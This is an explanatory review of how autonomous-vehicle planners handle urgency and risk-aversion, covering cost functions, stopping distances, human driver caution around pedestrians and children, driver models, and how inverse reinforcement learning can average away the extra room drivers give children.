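# Urgency and risk-aversion in learned decision-making for autonomous vehicles

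## What do urgency and risk-aversion mean for a machine that drives?

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle that drives itself for all or part of a journey. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) sense the surroundings, and software uses their data to steer, accelerate and brake. The planner is the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's next movements. It outputs a trajectory, which is a planned path and the speed at each point on it.

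Urgency is how soon and how hard a vehicle responds once a collision threatens. Risk-aversion means accepting a worse average outcome, such as a slower trip, to make a rare severe outcome less likely or less harmful. Human drivers show both when they slow down near a school, give a cyclist more room than a parked van, and brake hard when something runs into the road. Engineers can write these habits into a planner by hand, or train the planner on recorded driving and hope it learns them. Whether it does matters most to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, who have no vehicle body to protect them.

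### Choosing a trajectory by its cost

Many planners work by comparison. The planner generates a set of trajectories that the vehicle could physically follow, such as holding speed, easing off, stopping or moving over. A cost function gives each of them a number, where lower is better, and the vehicle follows the cheapest. *MP3* (2021), a system that maps, predicts and plans within one model, puts the rule in a single line, here slightly shortened:

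τ* = argmin f(τ, scene; w), over all τ in T(x₀)

T(x₀) is the set of candidate trajectories from the vehicle's current state x₀, f is the cost function with adjustable weights w, and τ* is the candidate with the lowest cost. Some planners use a score or reward instead, which is a cost with the sign reversed. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), for example, takes the highest-scoring trajectory from a list that its designers fixed in advance.

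The cost function of the hand-tuned planner in *QuAD* (2024) penalises hitting other road users, following too closely, accelerating harshly, straying from the middle of the lane or leaving it, speeding, and covering too little distance. It also penalises any situation in which even full braking would no longer prevent a collision.

These terms conflict, and their weights determine which plan the vehicle chooses. *Mosaic* (2026), a framework for combining hand-written and learned planners, gives comfort a weight of 2, progress 5 and time to collision 7. Suppose a vehicle has two candidate plans for passing a parked van, each scored from 0 to 1 on these terms. Holding speed scores 1 for comfort, 1 for progress and 0.6 for time to collision, for a weighted total of 11.2. Easing off scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, for a total of 11.4, so it wins. If an engineer raises the weight on progress from 5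 to 6, holding speed wins by 12.2 to 12.1. This makes the vehicle less careful around parked vans, even though the engineer changed nothing specific to vans.

Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021), in *How To Not Drive*, describe hand-designing the cost as common practice. The alternative is to learn the cost's weights or form from data. Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016), in *Watch This*, compared the two. They recorded 13 people driving a converted golf cart on the walkways and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, and trained a neural network on more than 25,000 stretches of that driving to assign low cost to the routes people took. At settings where both cost maps rejected every colliding path, the hand-written map also rejected 44% of the paths people had driven, while the best learned map rejected 21%. With one lidar tilted by one degree, the hand-written map rejected 97% and the learned map 53%.

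A learned cost can fit the world better than careful rules do, but it covers only what the training includes. Wulfmeier and colleagues removed pedestrians from their maps and left speed to a separate module, so their learned cost dealt with where to drive, not with slowing down for a child.

Other designs skip this comparison. A neural network takes in camera images and outputs a single trajectory, and it is trained until its trajectories resemble those of human drivers. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) notes that a single output leaves no alternative to judge the choice against. The network's priorities are also not written down as a list of weights, so finding them takes experiments.

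*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a network that writes out its reasoning in words before it produces a trajectory. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of its trajectories hit the obstacle. A simple classifier could tell from the network's internal signals, almost without error, whether the obstacle was there, so a failure to detect it does not explain the collisions. The planned speed mostly followed the vehicle's own recent speed, and removing the record of past motion from the input changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Without changing the network, Cercola and colleagues then added an explicit penalty for hazards while it generated each trajectory. With the obstacle's exact position supplied, the collision rate fell to 14.5%, which shows that the network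 could already brake but lacked a strong enough penalty for hitting the obstacle.

The two designs are becoming harder to tell apart. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that end-to-end planners, which run from sensor data to trajectory inside trained networks, now typically generate several candidates and score them. One reason, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that closeness to a recorded trajectory is a poor measure of quality, since the recording shows one driver's choice on one occasion. Xu and colleagues also point out that a weak set of candidates limits even a good scorer. For example, the scorer cannot pick a safe trajectory if every candidate hits a pedestrian.

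### Caution before the danger, braking after it

An autonomous vehicle shows anticipatory caution when it slows down or leaves more room before a conflict appears, and it responds urgently when it brakes hard or swerves after one has appeared. To anticipate a conflict, the vehicle has to rely on hints, such as a gap between parked cars. When it responds urgently, the hazard is in plain view, but the vehicle has very little time to act.

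*SENSE-VAD* (2026) describes a video clip that shows the difference between urgency and risk-aversion. A scooter rider drifts toward the kerb, loses balance and falls into the road, and a commercial autonomous vehicle swerves into the next lane and misses the rider. An attentive human driver might have slowed down when the rider began to wobble and never needed to swerve.

How much each kind of caution can achieve depends on the stopping distance:

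d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay between the hazard's appearance and the start of braking, and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance the vehicle travels at speed v during the delay. The second is the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) uses 8 m/s² as a common estimate of a passenger car's maximum deceleration on a dry road.

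Suppose a person steps out 8 m ahead of a car that brakes at that rate. (A Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in an encounter of this general kind.)

| Speed | Delay | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph (7.6 m/s) | 0.2 s | 1.5 + 3.6 = 5.1 m | stops about 2.9 m short |
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 0.2 s | 2.2 + 7.8 = 10.0 m | hits at about 13 mph |
| 17 mph (7.6 m/s) | 1 s | 7.6 + 3.6 = 11.2 m | hits at about 16 mph |

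The car at 25 mph responds just as fast as the one that stops in time. Even with no delay it would need 7.8 m to stop, so the problem is almost entirely the speed it was doing before anyone appeared. The car with the one-second delay was at a suitable speed but covered 7.6 of the 8 m before it began to brake. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a delay of 1.5 s as typical of a human driver. With that delay, the impact would be at the full 17 mph.

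*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates encounters in which a pedestrian, cyclist or car emerges from behind an obstruction. In a "Reactive" test, at least one safe manoeuvre remains after the hazard comes into view. In an "Anticipatory" test, the search found a safe manoeuvre only for a vehicle with an earlier view. A simple rule-based planner that responds only to visible traffic hit the pedestrian in 6.5% of the Reactive tests and 100% of the Anticipatory ones. The 100% partly reflects how the tests were selected, since Anticipatory encounters are ones that a very similar vehicle could no longer escape. The results for a slower variant of the same planner are more informative. It hit the pedestrian in 0.2% of the Reactive tests and 11.6% of the Anticipatory ones, but it also travelled less far. In four seconds of clear road in the Anticipatory scenes, it covered a median of 23.9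 m, compared with 40.9 m for the faster version.

A vehicle's speed and any delay in its response both affect whether it still has a safe manoeuvre. When Ma and colleagues regenerated the tests around a reference vehicle with a 20% lower target speed, about half of the Anticipatory encounters with pedestrians and cyclists became Reactive, meaning that braking on sight was enough. Starting the response 0.3 s late left no safe manoeuvre in about 15% of the Reactive tests, and 0.5 s late in about 22%.

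Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, was careful in routine driving but poor in emergencies when Liu and colleagues tested it in a simulation of the University of Michigan's Mcity track. When following another car, it fell into their most cautious category in every test. At marked crosswalks, it hit nobody in 150 runs and usually waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it collided in 78 of 99 runs.

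The car was travelling at only 5 m/s (11 mph). By the formula above, a car at that speed with a 0.2 s delay and full braking stops in about 2.6 m, and in every one of those collisions it had at least 6.6 m in which to stop. When the software braked, it started 1.0 to 3.1 s into the encounter. In three quarters of the runs where Liu and colleagues could compare its braking with the braking needed, it braked too softly to stop 0.75 m short of the pedestrian. They gave the software the positions of all road users directly, so perception errors were not the cause.

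Training can also teach a network to respond urgently without making it much more cautious in general. Theodoridis and colleagues pasted pedestrians and stationary cars into real road scenes, in the vehicle's path, and gave the scenes to six networks that output trajectories directly. Most of the networks barely changed their plans. The team then briefly retrained one of them, ReCogDrive, on similar edited scenes with hard braking as the target. Putting the object in view raised the share of safe trajectories by 0.5 percentage points before the retraining and by 41.4 points afterwards. On the unedited scenes, the retrained network planned a markedly shorter distance in only 0.9% of cases. The test evaluated only single plans, so it doesn't show whether the original networks would have reacted a moment later.

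### Three places where caution can enter

Engineers can make a planner more cautious through the cost of each outcome, the way it combines uncertain costs, or hard constraints. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) proposes a planner with a version of each. The planner samples 512 trajectories, predicts six ways the scene may unfold, and gives every trajectory a cost between 0 and 100 in each of the six.

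Training determines how badly a planner scores each outcome. Abouelazm and colleagues required a candidate trajectory that collides or leaves the road to score clearly worse than the human driver's trajectory, even if the two lie close together. When the scoring was trained only on distance from the human trajectory, 0.20% of the resulting plans collided on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving. Adding the penalties for collisions and leaving the road reduced this to 0.07%.

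A planner needs a way to combine costs across possible futures, because the same trajectory can have a low cost if a pedestrian waits and a very high one if the pedestrian steps out. Suppose the cost is 5 with a probability of 95% and 90 with a probability of 5%. The average is 9.25 and the worst case is 90, so a planner that uses the average may well drive on where one that uses the worst case slows down. Abouelazm and colleagues use the worst case for the first second of the plan and the average after that, because the vehicle's next movement should be safe whichever future occurs. Measures such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, fall between the average and the worst case.

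A hard constraint rules out a trajectory regardless of its other merits. *Mosaic* multiplies by three safety scores, so if any of them is zero, the total is zero however much progress the trajectory makes. Abouelazm and colleagues let an outside signal, such as a red light reported by radio, raise a trajectory's cost to the maximum. This is slightly weaker than a hard constraint because the planner still picks the lowest-cost candidate when all of them are at the maximum. A constraint is a designed margin when engineers set a minimum distance or a speed limit that training cannot change.

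Waymo, which runs driverless cars in several cities, combines a learned driver with a separate layer of this kind. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer checks every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints" and traffic laws, because the decisions of a network that turns pixels straight into steering are hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, similarly argued against competitors' growing reliance on single networks in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, though the Alpamayo experiments fit it well. The checking layer is itself partly AI, so it can still be wrong about whether a trajectory breaks a hard limit.

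Any override also needs a threshold for when it triggers. In simulated crossing encounters, the emergency-braking method in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) braked in only 1.12% of the runs that needed no braking, but it missed 24.2% of the collisions that braking could have prevented.

Too much caution can also cause problems. While turning left on a green light, Autoware stopped for a car that it wrongly predicted would run a red light, and blocked the traffic behind it. Needless braking can even cause collisions. When Ma and colleagues trained a planner to avoid hidden hazards, the share of encounters with contact rose from 3.4% to 23.4% in replays of ordinary recorded traffic. Most of these contacts were with following cars, which could not brake in the replay.

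## How do human drivers become cautious, and how do they react to sudden hazards?

Most learned cost functions are trained on recordings of human driving, and human drivers are also the usual standard for judging an autonomous vehicle. Both uses make sense only if people drive carefully around those they could hurt. Measurements on the road partly support this assumption, but the support is weakest for driving around children.

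### How careful people are in practice

Harré compared the speeds of passing cars with drivers' own estimates in *Discrepancy between actual and estimated speeds of drivers*, with no children present, with children playing with a ball on the footpath, and with children waiting to cross. MoBikeFed's *Drivers think they drive slower around children but really don't* (2004) gives figures that appear to come from this study. The measured speed was 35 mph with no pedestrians around and 33 mph with children waiting to cross, though drivers thought they passed the waiting children at 21 mph. Slowing from 35 to 33 mph shortens the braking distance by about 11%, compared with 64% for slowing to 21 mph.

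Outside junior schools, Thompson and colleagues measured a mean speed of 28.4 mph, and 36% of vehicles broke the 30 mph limit. Children at the roadside made no difference to vehicles' speed or distance from the kerb. Only groups of ten or more pedestrians had an effect, reducing speeds by just 1 mph. These measurements are old, and drivers' habits near schools may have changed. Travelwest's *Speeds of drivers in the presence of child pedestrians*, a short evidence review, adds a Swedish study of marked crossings in which the pedestrian's age made no difference to how drivers behaved.

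Drivers can also show caution by moving over. In the simulator experiment in *Young drivers perception of adult and child pedestrians*, 65 men aged 18 to 24 approached an adult or a child who might cross the street. Fewer slowed down for the child than for the adult, and they approached the child faster, even though they looked at both pedestrians equally soon. But they kept farther away from the child. The extra distance helps if the child takes one step off the kerb, but much less if the child runs.

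There is some evidence that drivers in real traffic take more care around vulnerable pedestrians. In *What factors influence driver behaviour characteristics when pedestrians cross the road?*, Varotto, Srinivasan Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2026) used recordings from private cars in France and the UK that had covered about 400,000 km. They studied 69 encounters in which the car was heading straight towards someone crossing and a camera estimated that it was less than two seconds from hitting them. Allowing for the car's speed and other circumstances, drivers' peak braking was about 68% harder for children, teenagers and elderly people than for other adults. But only seven of the pedestrians were in this group, and only one was a child. The sample also leaves out the most cautious drivers, since anyone who slowed down early enough would never have come within two seconds of a collision.

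Drivers' expectations seem to have mattered a lot. In the 12 encounters where the pedestrian crossed while the driver had a green light, drivers braked about 46% less hard, and their minimum time to the pedestrian's crossing point was 0.4 s shorter. Varotto and colleagues suggest that a driver with a green light doesn't expect anyone to cross. When other pedestrians were present before the encounter, drivers braked roughly twice as hard, perhaps because they expected more people to follow. The only driver who wasn't looking towards the pedestrian beforehand braked at 6.5 m/s², the hardest braking in the set.

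Drivers are less willing to yield to pedestrians when they are going faster. Streetsblog's *Drivers much more likely to yield to pedestrians on 20 mph streets* (2015) describes a study that grouped streets by the speed that 85% of drivers stayed at or below. About 75% of drivers slowed enough to let a pedestrian cross at 20 mph, compared with around 40% at 30 mph and less than 20% near 40 mph. Faster drivers have to slow down more to yield, though fast streets may also differ from slow ones in other ways.

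Researchers usually measure drivers' caution around cyclists by the gap they leave when overtaking. *Driver Behavior When Overtaking Cyclists Riding in Different Group Configurations* reviews a study in which an oncoming vehicle influenced the manoeuvre most, while the car's speed, the lane width and the speed limit had no significant effect. A later analysis found that drivers left less room when there was oncoming traffic. *A Sensor-Based and GIS-Linked Analysis of Road Characteristics Influencing Lateral Passing Distance* cites German data on more than 30,000 overtaking manoeuvres, in which drivers left smaller gaps on roads with limited sight distance and high speed limits. A planner that copied these drivers would therefore leave cyclists less room on roads where a close pass is especially dangerous.

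In a simulator study by Edquist and colleagues, drivers slowed down and moved away from cars parked along the street (cited in Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020, *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*). Their behaviour doesn't show whether they were worried about the cars or about someone stepping out from between them.

### The Driver's Risk Field

The Driver's Risk Field, a model by Kolekar and colleagues, can reproduce the slowing from the cars alone. It builds on a 1976 theory by Näätänen and Summala, in which the risk a driver perceives is the believed probability of an event multiplied by its consequence, and the driver takes corrective action only when this risk exceeds a personal threshold.

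The field is a grid of numbers covering the road ahead. Each number represents how strongly the driver believes that the car could be at that point within the next few seconds, given that people neither see nor steer perfectly. The numbers are highest close to the car and along the path it would follow if the driver held the steering wheel still. For a point at distance s along this path and d to the side of it, the height of the field is:

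z = p(s − vT)² · exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ = (m + k|δ|)s + c

Here v is the car's speed, T is how far ahead in time the driver looks, δ is the steering angle and σ is the width of the field. The remaining letters are constants. The field reaches further at higher speeds and widens when the driver turns the wheel. Using a different k for the inside and outside of a bend lets the model reproduce the way people cut corners.

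The model multiplies each height by the cost of whatever is at that point, then adds up the results to get the perceived risk. An empty lane costs 0, the area outside the lane 500 and a car 2,500. (The units are arbitrary, and the heights aren't true probabilities because they can exceed 1.)

For example, with the constants that Kolekar and colleagues fitted, a point on a parked car 10 m ahead and 1 m to the side of the path adds about 1,460 to the risk at 10 m/s and about 4,230 at 15 m/s. If the path runs half a metre further from the car, the contribution at 10 m/s falls to about 130. Slowing down and moving over both reduce the same quantity, but in this case a small sideways movement reduces it by a much larger factor.

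The controller that turns this risk into driving works as follows:

- If the risk is below the threshold, the car heads for its desired speed and follows the road.
- If the risk is above the threshold, the controller looks for a steering angle that would bring it back below. When it finds one, it steers just enough and can keep accelerating.
- If no steering angle is enough, it uses the best one available and slows down.

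Unlike a planner that always picks the best-scoring trajectory, this approach lets the car drift within its lane as long as the risk stays acceptable, as human drivers do. The preference for steering over braking also resembles the behavior of the young men in the simulator, who kept farther from the child but drove faster.

Kolekar and colleagues fitted the model's constants using one 25-year-old volunteer, who made ten normal runs and ten faster ones on a simulated track. The model's speed and position mostly stayed within the spread of the volunteer's runs. To reproduce the faster driving, they left the field, which represents the driver's beliefs about the road, unchanged. They raised the threshold for how much risk the driver tolerates from 3,000 to 5,200, raised the desired speed by about a fifth and made the car accelerate more readily.

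They then compared the model with published studies of human drivers in seven kinds of situation.

| Situation | What the model did, in line with earlier studies of people |
|---|---|
| Curves | Cut corners more and drove more slowly on tighter curves |
| Lane width | Drove faster and wandered more in wider lanes |
| Car parked partly on the road | Slowed down and moved away from it |
| Danger beside the road | Moved away from danger on one side, and slowed down for danger on both |
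| Following a car | Kept a similar time gap at different speeds, and braked harder when approaching faster |
| Overtaking | Took a longer distance to pass a faster car |
| Oncoming traffic | Moved away from it and slowed down, though one of two human studies found no slowing |

The model gets an impressive number of these right for one fitted to a single person. However, the comparisons only cover the direction of each effect, so it could slow down for a parked car much more or much less than people do. Unlike a competent driver, it also didn't fully return to its own lane after overtaking, and Kolekar and colleagues expect that it would speed up at an intersection, where the extra tarmac looks like free space.

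The obstacles in all seven situations were identical cars, with no pedestrians or cyclists. In principle, an engineer could give a person a higher cost than a car, and the model would leave more room or slow down more. Nobody tested this, and someone would still have to decide how much higher the cost should be. The model's field also ignores uncertainty about how other road users will move, and it can only multiply the cost of things already on the map. A child hidden behind a van isn't on the map, so the car would slow down only as much as the van requires.

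*Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) adds uncertainty about other drivers to the idea of a risk threshold. It simulates two drivers merging into one lane, each with a plan and beliefs about where the other will go. In this framework, a driver with a low threshold changes plan early, while one with a high threshold carries on and benefits from the other's caution. The paper does not compare the simulation quantitatively with human drivers.

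### Slowing down for someone who may not be there

A model that slows down for a hidden pedestrian has to represent the possibility that the pedestrian exists. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, do this with active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring about the observations that it prefers and expects. The simulated driver imagines many possible plans up to four seconds ahead and follows one with a low expected free energy:

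G = −E[log P(o)] − E[D(Q(s|o), Q(s))]

P(o) is high for observations o that the driver wants, such as travelling at the speed limit and not hitting anyone. D measures how much an observation would change the driver's beliefs Q about the state of the world s. The formula therefore favours plans that lead to the observations the driver wants, as an ordinary cost function would, but also plans that let the driver learn about the state of the world.

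The preferences already give the driver a reason to slow down early. Engström and colleagues use a bell curve for acceleration, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². Taking the logarithm gives a penalty of 2a² for each time step of braking at a. Braking at 1 m/s² for four steps adds up to a penalty of 8, while losing the same speed in a single step at 4 m/s² gives a penalty of 32. A driver who may have to stop therefore incurs a much smaller penalty by braking gently before knowing for sure than by waiting and braking hard.

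In the simulation, a car approaches a large parked vehicle at 10 m/s. The driver believes there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian is behind it and will step out. The car slows down, then speeds up again once the driver can see that nobody is there. When Engström and colleagues also let the car move sideways, it moved left to give the driver an earlier view behind the parked vehicle. The driver could then see that nobody was there after about two seconds instead of three, so the car lost less time.

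With the belief set to 0%, the car drove past at full speed and didn't move over to look. Engström and colleagues compare this to a novice who hasn't yet learned how often people step out, or a drunk driver who is too sure that nobody will. Experience might have a similar effect. Varotto and colleagues review a simulator study by Angioi and Bassani in which drivers who knew the route went faster and left less time before a possible collision with pedestrians. Many uneventful trips may have taught them that nobody steps out, though familiarity could change driving for other reasons.

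Engström and colleagues didn't compare the slowing or the sideways movement with human data. They also chose the 20% figure themselves, and the pedestrian could appear in only one place. Older experiments support the general idea that uncertainty makes people slow down. Senders and colleagues, whose work Engström and colleagues describe, had people drive in a helmet with a visor that repeatedly blocked their view. The longer the view was blocked, the slower they drove. When the experimenters set the speed and let drivers control the visor, the drivers chose shorter blocked periods at higher speeds.

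### Reacting once the hazard appears

The model of how drivers slow near blocked views would respond to a sudden hazard faster than people do, so Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) added several human limitations to it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*.

The first limitation is that the simulated driver perceives only the size of the image that the car ahead makes on the eye and how fast that image is growing (called looming), not the car's exact distance and speed. For a car of width w at distance r, closing at speed u, the image grows at roughly wu/r². At twice the distance, looming is a quarter as strong, and below a certain level the driver doesn't notice it. This is why people can be slow to realise that a distant car is braking.

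The simulated driver then predicts many movements of the other vehicle, with a bias towards those that obey the rules. For example, it assumes that an oncoming car will probably stay in its lane and that a car without priority will probably yield. If the other vehicle starts breaking a rule, the driver stops assuming that it will obey and considers more dangerous possibilities. Without this bias, the driver was unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic, because almost any nearby car could physically swerve into its path. Autoware was similarly overcautious when it stopped needlessly for a car that it wrongly predicted would run a red light.

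At each step, Schumann and colleagues calculate how badly the simulated driver's current plan is expected to turn out, which they treat as surprise, and add it to a running total. The driver looks for a new plan only when the total reaches a threshold, and even then can consider only a limited number of plans. A worse situation raises the total faster, so the driver reacts sooner.

In one simulated emergency, a driver is following another car at 15 m/s, 1.5 s behind it, when the other car brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 s to perceive the braking, surprise takes another 0.6 s to reach the threshold, and moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake takes 0.2 s. The driver's car begins to slow down after 1.4 s, by which time it has travelled 21 m.

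Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, then tried it on a third without further changes.

In 896 simulations of a car ahead braking suddenly, with different speeds and gaps, the model closely matched the main patterns in a meta-analysis of human response times and in braking data from real roads. It responded later when the gap was longer and braked harder when there was less time left. There was too little human data on when drivers swerve instead of braking to test the model properly on that choice.

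In a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane at one of three angles, with 21 or 22 human responses recorded for each. At the steepest angle, most people escaped by steering towards the opposite lane, and at the shallowest, they typically steered towards the shoulder. At the middle angle, most people crashed, even though they had as much time to respond as at the other angles. The model reproduced this pattern and crashed in 82.3% of its runs at the middle angle. Its median response times were close to the human ones, except at the shallowest angle, where it typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

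Schumann and colleagues also tested the model on a situation it hadn't been adjusted for, in which a car turns right at a red light without yielding. They compared the model with the first responses of 52 people in a Canadian simulator study. People and the model usually avoided the car when it pulled out from a standstill, but often hit it when it never stopped. Their median response times were generally within 0.2 s of each other. This is better evidence for the model than the close match in the other two situations, because Schumann and colleagues couldn't have tuned the model to get this result. The model's responses varied less than people's, probably because it represented a single driver.

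Removing parts of the model one at a time helps explain why people crash. When the simulated driver could consider ten times as many plans, the crash rate at the middle angle fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. Almost all the crashes with the turning car disappeared when the driver no longer assumed that others would obey the rules, and also when it replanned at once instead of waiting for surprise to build up.

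A machine doesn't need time to move a foot between pedals, but it shouldn't necessarily drop all these limitations, because faster reactions weren't always better. Without the build-up of surprise, the simulated driver braked at once when an oncoming car came slightly into the driver's lane, stopped completely, and could no longer steer out of the way. It mostly crashed, although people usually escape this situation. When the simulated driver predicted the other car's path with perfect confidence, it avoided every crash at the junction and with the oncoming car. But Schumann and colleagues warn that swerving early could cause a crash if the oncoming car returned to its own lane.

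All three situations involve other vehicles, not pedestrians or cyclists. This is a serious gap, because the model can't be applied to them unchanged. Looming describes objects straight ahead, so the model would need a different account of what the driver perceives when a person steps in from the side. It also includes no data on how strongly drivers expect a child to stay on the pavement, or on whether they would react sooner to a child than to a car. Researchers propose using models like this as a benchmark for autonomous vehicles, but this one has not yet been shown to be suitable for encounters with pedestrians.

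The other vehicle in these tests also never reacts to the driver. Pedestrians often do react, and drivers respond in turn.

### What drivers and pedestrians respond to in each other

*Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Noonan, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to study real encounters between drivers and pedestrians. This method infers the cost function that would make people's behaviour a good choice. The study applied it to both drivers and pedestrians, and compared official crossings with places where people walked across the road without one.

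At official crossings, the important features were whether the pedestrian paused, changes in acceleration, and the time gap between driver and pedestrian. Elsewhere, distance and whether the two looked at each other mattered more. An earlier study from the same laboratory, summarised in MIT AgeLab's *Interdependence of driver and pedestrian behavior in naturalistic roadway behavior*, similarly found that drivers and pedestrians guided each other's behaviour where there was no marked crossing. A single fixed set of weights may therefore be unable to capture human caution, and a planner that receives only positions and speeds would miss the glances.

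The priorities Noonan and colleagues inferred describe what people respond to, which isn't necessarily what keeps a pedestrian safe. In the French and British recordings, drivers braked about 1.8 times as hard when the pedestrian looked towards the car, although there were only seven such cases. Varotto and colleagues suggest that a glance makes the intention to cross clearer. But a pedestrian who hasn't looked may not know the car is there, so a careful driver would want to brake at least as hard for them.

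## How is a driving cost learned from people, and does caution come with it?

Noonan and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to study drivers and pedestrians. Engineers can also use it to learn a planner's cost function from recordings of people driving. The vehicle will drive more carefully around children only if the recorded drivers did so and the cost function can tell a child from an adult.

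### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Many cost functions can explain the same driving. A function that assigns zero cost to every trajectory, for example, makes every drive optimal. People also drive inconsistently, so no sensible cost function makes every recorded drive optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) addresses both problems with a probabilistic model in which people usually choose low-cost trajectories but sometimes choose higher-cost ones.

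The method describes each trajectory τ by a list of features f(τ), such as its speed, its hardest braking and its distance from the nearest pedestrian. The average of these features over the recorded drives is f̄. Many probability distributions P over trajectories have the average f̄, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ). This is the most evenly spread distribution that matches the recorded average, so choosing it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the recordings.

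To find this distribution, give each feature a multiplier w, give the total probability a multiplier λ, and set the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 − λ − w·f(τ) = 0

Rearranging gives:

P(τ) = exp(−w·f(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−w·f(τ′)) over all candidates τ′

The cost of a trajectory τ is w·f(τ), the sum of each feature times its weight. If one trajectory's cost is 1 higher than another's, people are about 37% as likely to choose it.

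Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded drives most probable. The average log-probability of those drives is L = −w·f̄ − log Z, and its gradient is:

∂L/∂w = E[f] − f̄

E[f] is the average of the features under the model. If the model brakes harder than people do, training raises the weight on braking, which penalizes hard braking more. Training stops when the model's averages match the human averages.

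For example, suppose a car can pass a crossing at 5, 8 or 11 m/s, and people average 6.5 m/s. With a weight of zero on speed, all three speeds are equally likely and the model averages 8 m/s. The gradient is 1.5, so the weight rises. It settles at about 0.28, which gives the three speeds probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6% and an average of 6.5 m/s.

### How children lose their extra room

The gradient depends only on averages, which can hide differences in behaviour between situations. Suppose drivers leave adults 1.0 m of room and children 2.0 m, and 5% of the pedestrians they pass are children. The average clearance is 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 1.05 m.

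An engineer now fits a cost that depends only on the clearance c. A single weight on c would make the car prefer either as much room as possible or as little as possible. The engineer therefore uses both c and c² as features, which allows the cost to have a preferred clearance m:

cost = w(c − m)²

With this cost, the fitted probabilities form a bell curve centered on m, so m must be 1.05 metres to match the human average. A planner that follows the lowest-cost trajectory will then pass everyone at that distance, which gives adults 5 cm more room than human drivers do and children 95 cm less.

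A common test of such a planner measures how far it strays from human driving on average. Here the average error is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 m. The planner looks accurate to within 10 cm, even though it gives children only slightly more than half the room that drivers gave them.

The obvious repair is a feature k that equals 1 when the pedestrian is a child and 0 otherwise. On its own, this does nothing. Every candidate trajectory in a scene has the same value of k, so it adds the same amount to every cost and cancels out of the probabilities. The feature has to change the preferred clearance:

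cost = w(c − m − bk)²

This adds the product k × c to the list of features. Its average in the recordings is 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.10, and the model must now match that as well as the overall average clearance of 1.05 m. The model's average clearance must therefore be 0.10/0.05 = 2.0 m for children and (1.05 − 0.10)/0.95 = 1.0 m for adults. It keeps the wider clearance for children even though they are a small share of the encounters, as long as the recordings contain enough children to estimate their average.

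The repair also depends on recognising children. If the perception software identifies only half of them and treats the rest as adults, the car leaves the unrecognised children about 1.03 m. The feature also captures extra caution around children only if drivers show it. In Thompson's measurements outside junior schools, children at the roadside made no difference to how far cars kept from the kerb, so a cost fitted to those drivers would set b to about zero.

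### What a network needs to find the feature itself

A deep neural network can calculate the cost directly from sensor data, without a list of features. Training uses the same gradient as before, but passes it back through the network to adjust its weights. In principle, the network could learn on its own that children get more room.

A learned cost can treat children differently from adults only if its input distinguishes them, for example by height or the way they move. The cost must also include pedestrians. The network used by Wulfmeier and colleagues received the average height, the variation in height and the visibility of each 25 cm square of ground. Pedestrians showed up in this data as spots of high variation, but the finished cost maps covered only fixed surroundings.

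The recordings also have to show children without the things that usually appear alongside them. If nearly all the recorded children are near schools, the network may learn to leave more room near a school sign, and then pass a child on an ordinary street as closely as it would pass an adult.

Even with suitable data, learning the distinction may improve predictions only slightly. Suppose clearances also vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 m for unrelated reasons, such as oncoming traffic. Whether a pedestrian is a child would then explain about 16% of the total variance in clearance if 5% of pedestrians are children, but only 2% if 0.5% are. A network with limited data could easily miss the smaller effect, and truly dangerous moments are even rarer.

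The same averaging can happen across drivers. In *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, Koev (2026) describes how a single reward fitted to a mix of calm and aggressive drivers typically collapses into an "arbitrary average". Koev instead splits the reward into the vehicle's own progress and its effect on its neighbours. A designer then chooses the social behaviour to aim for, including how considerate the vehicle should be, rather than leaving this to be learned from the recordings. This worked in a grid world and in simulated traffic.

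### Direct imitation averages too

Networks that copy human trajectories directly, without a cost function, have the same problem. Training usually penalises the distance between the network's trajectory and the recorded one. If the network can't tell children from adults and the penalty is the squared distance, the best single clearance m minimises:

0.95(m − 1.0)² + 0.05(m − 2.0)²

The answer is again 1.05 m. If we use the distance instead of its square, the best answer is the median, 1.0 m, and the children have no influence on it.

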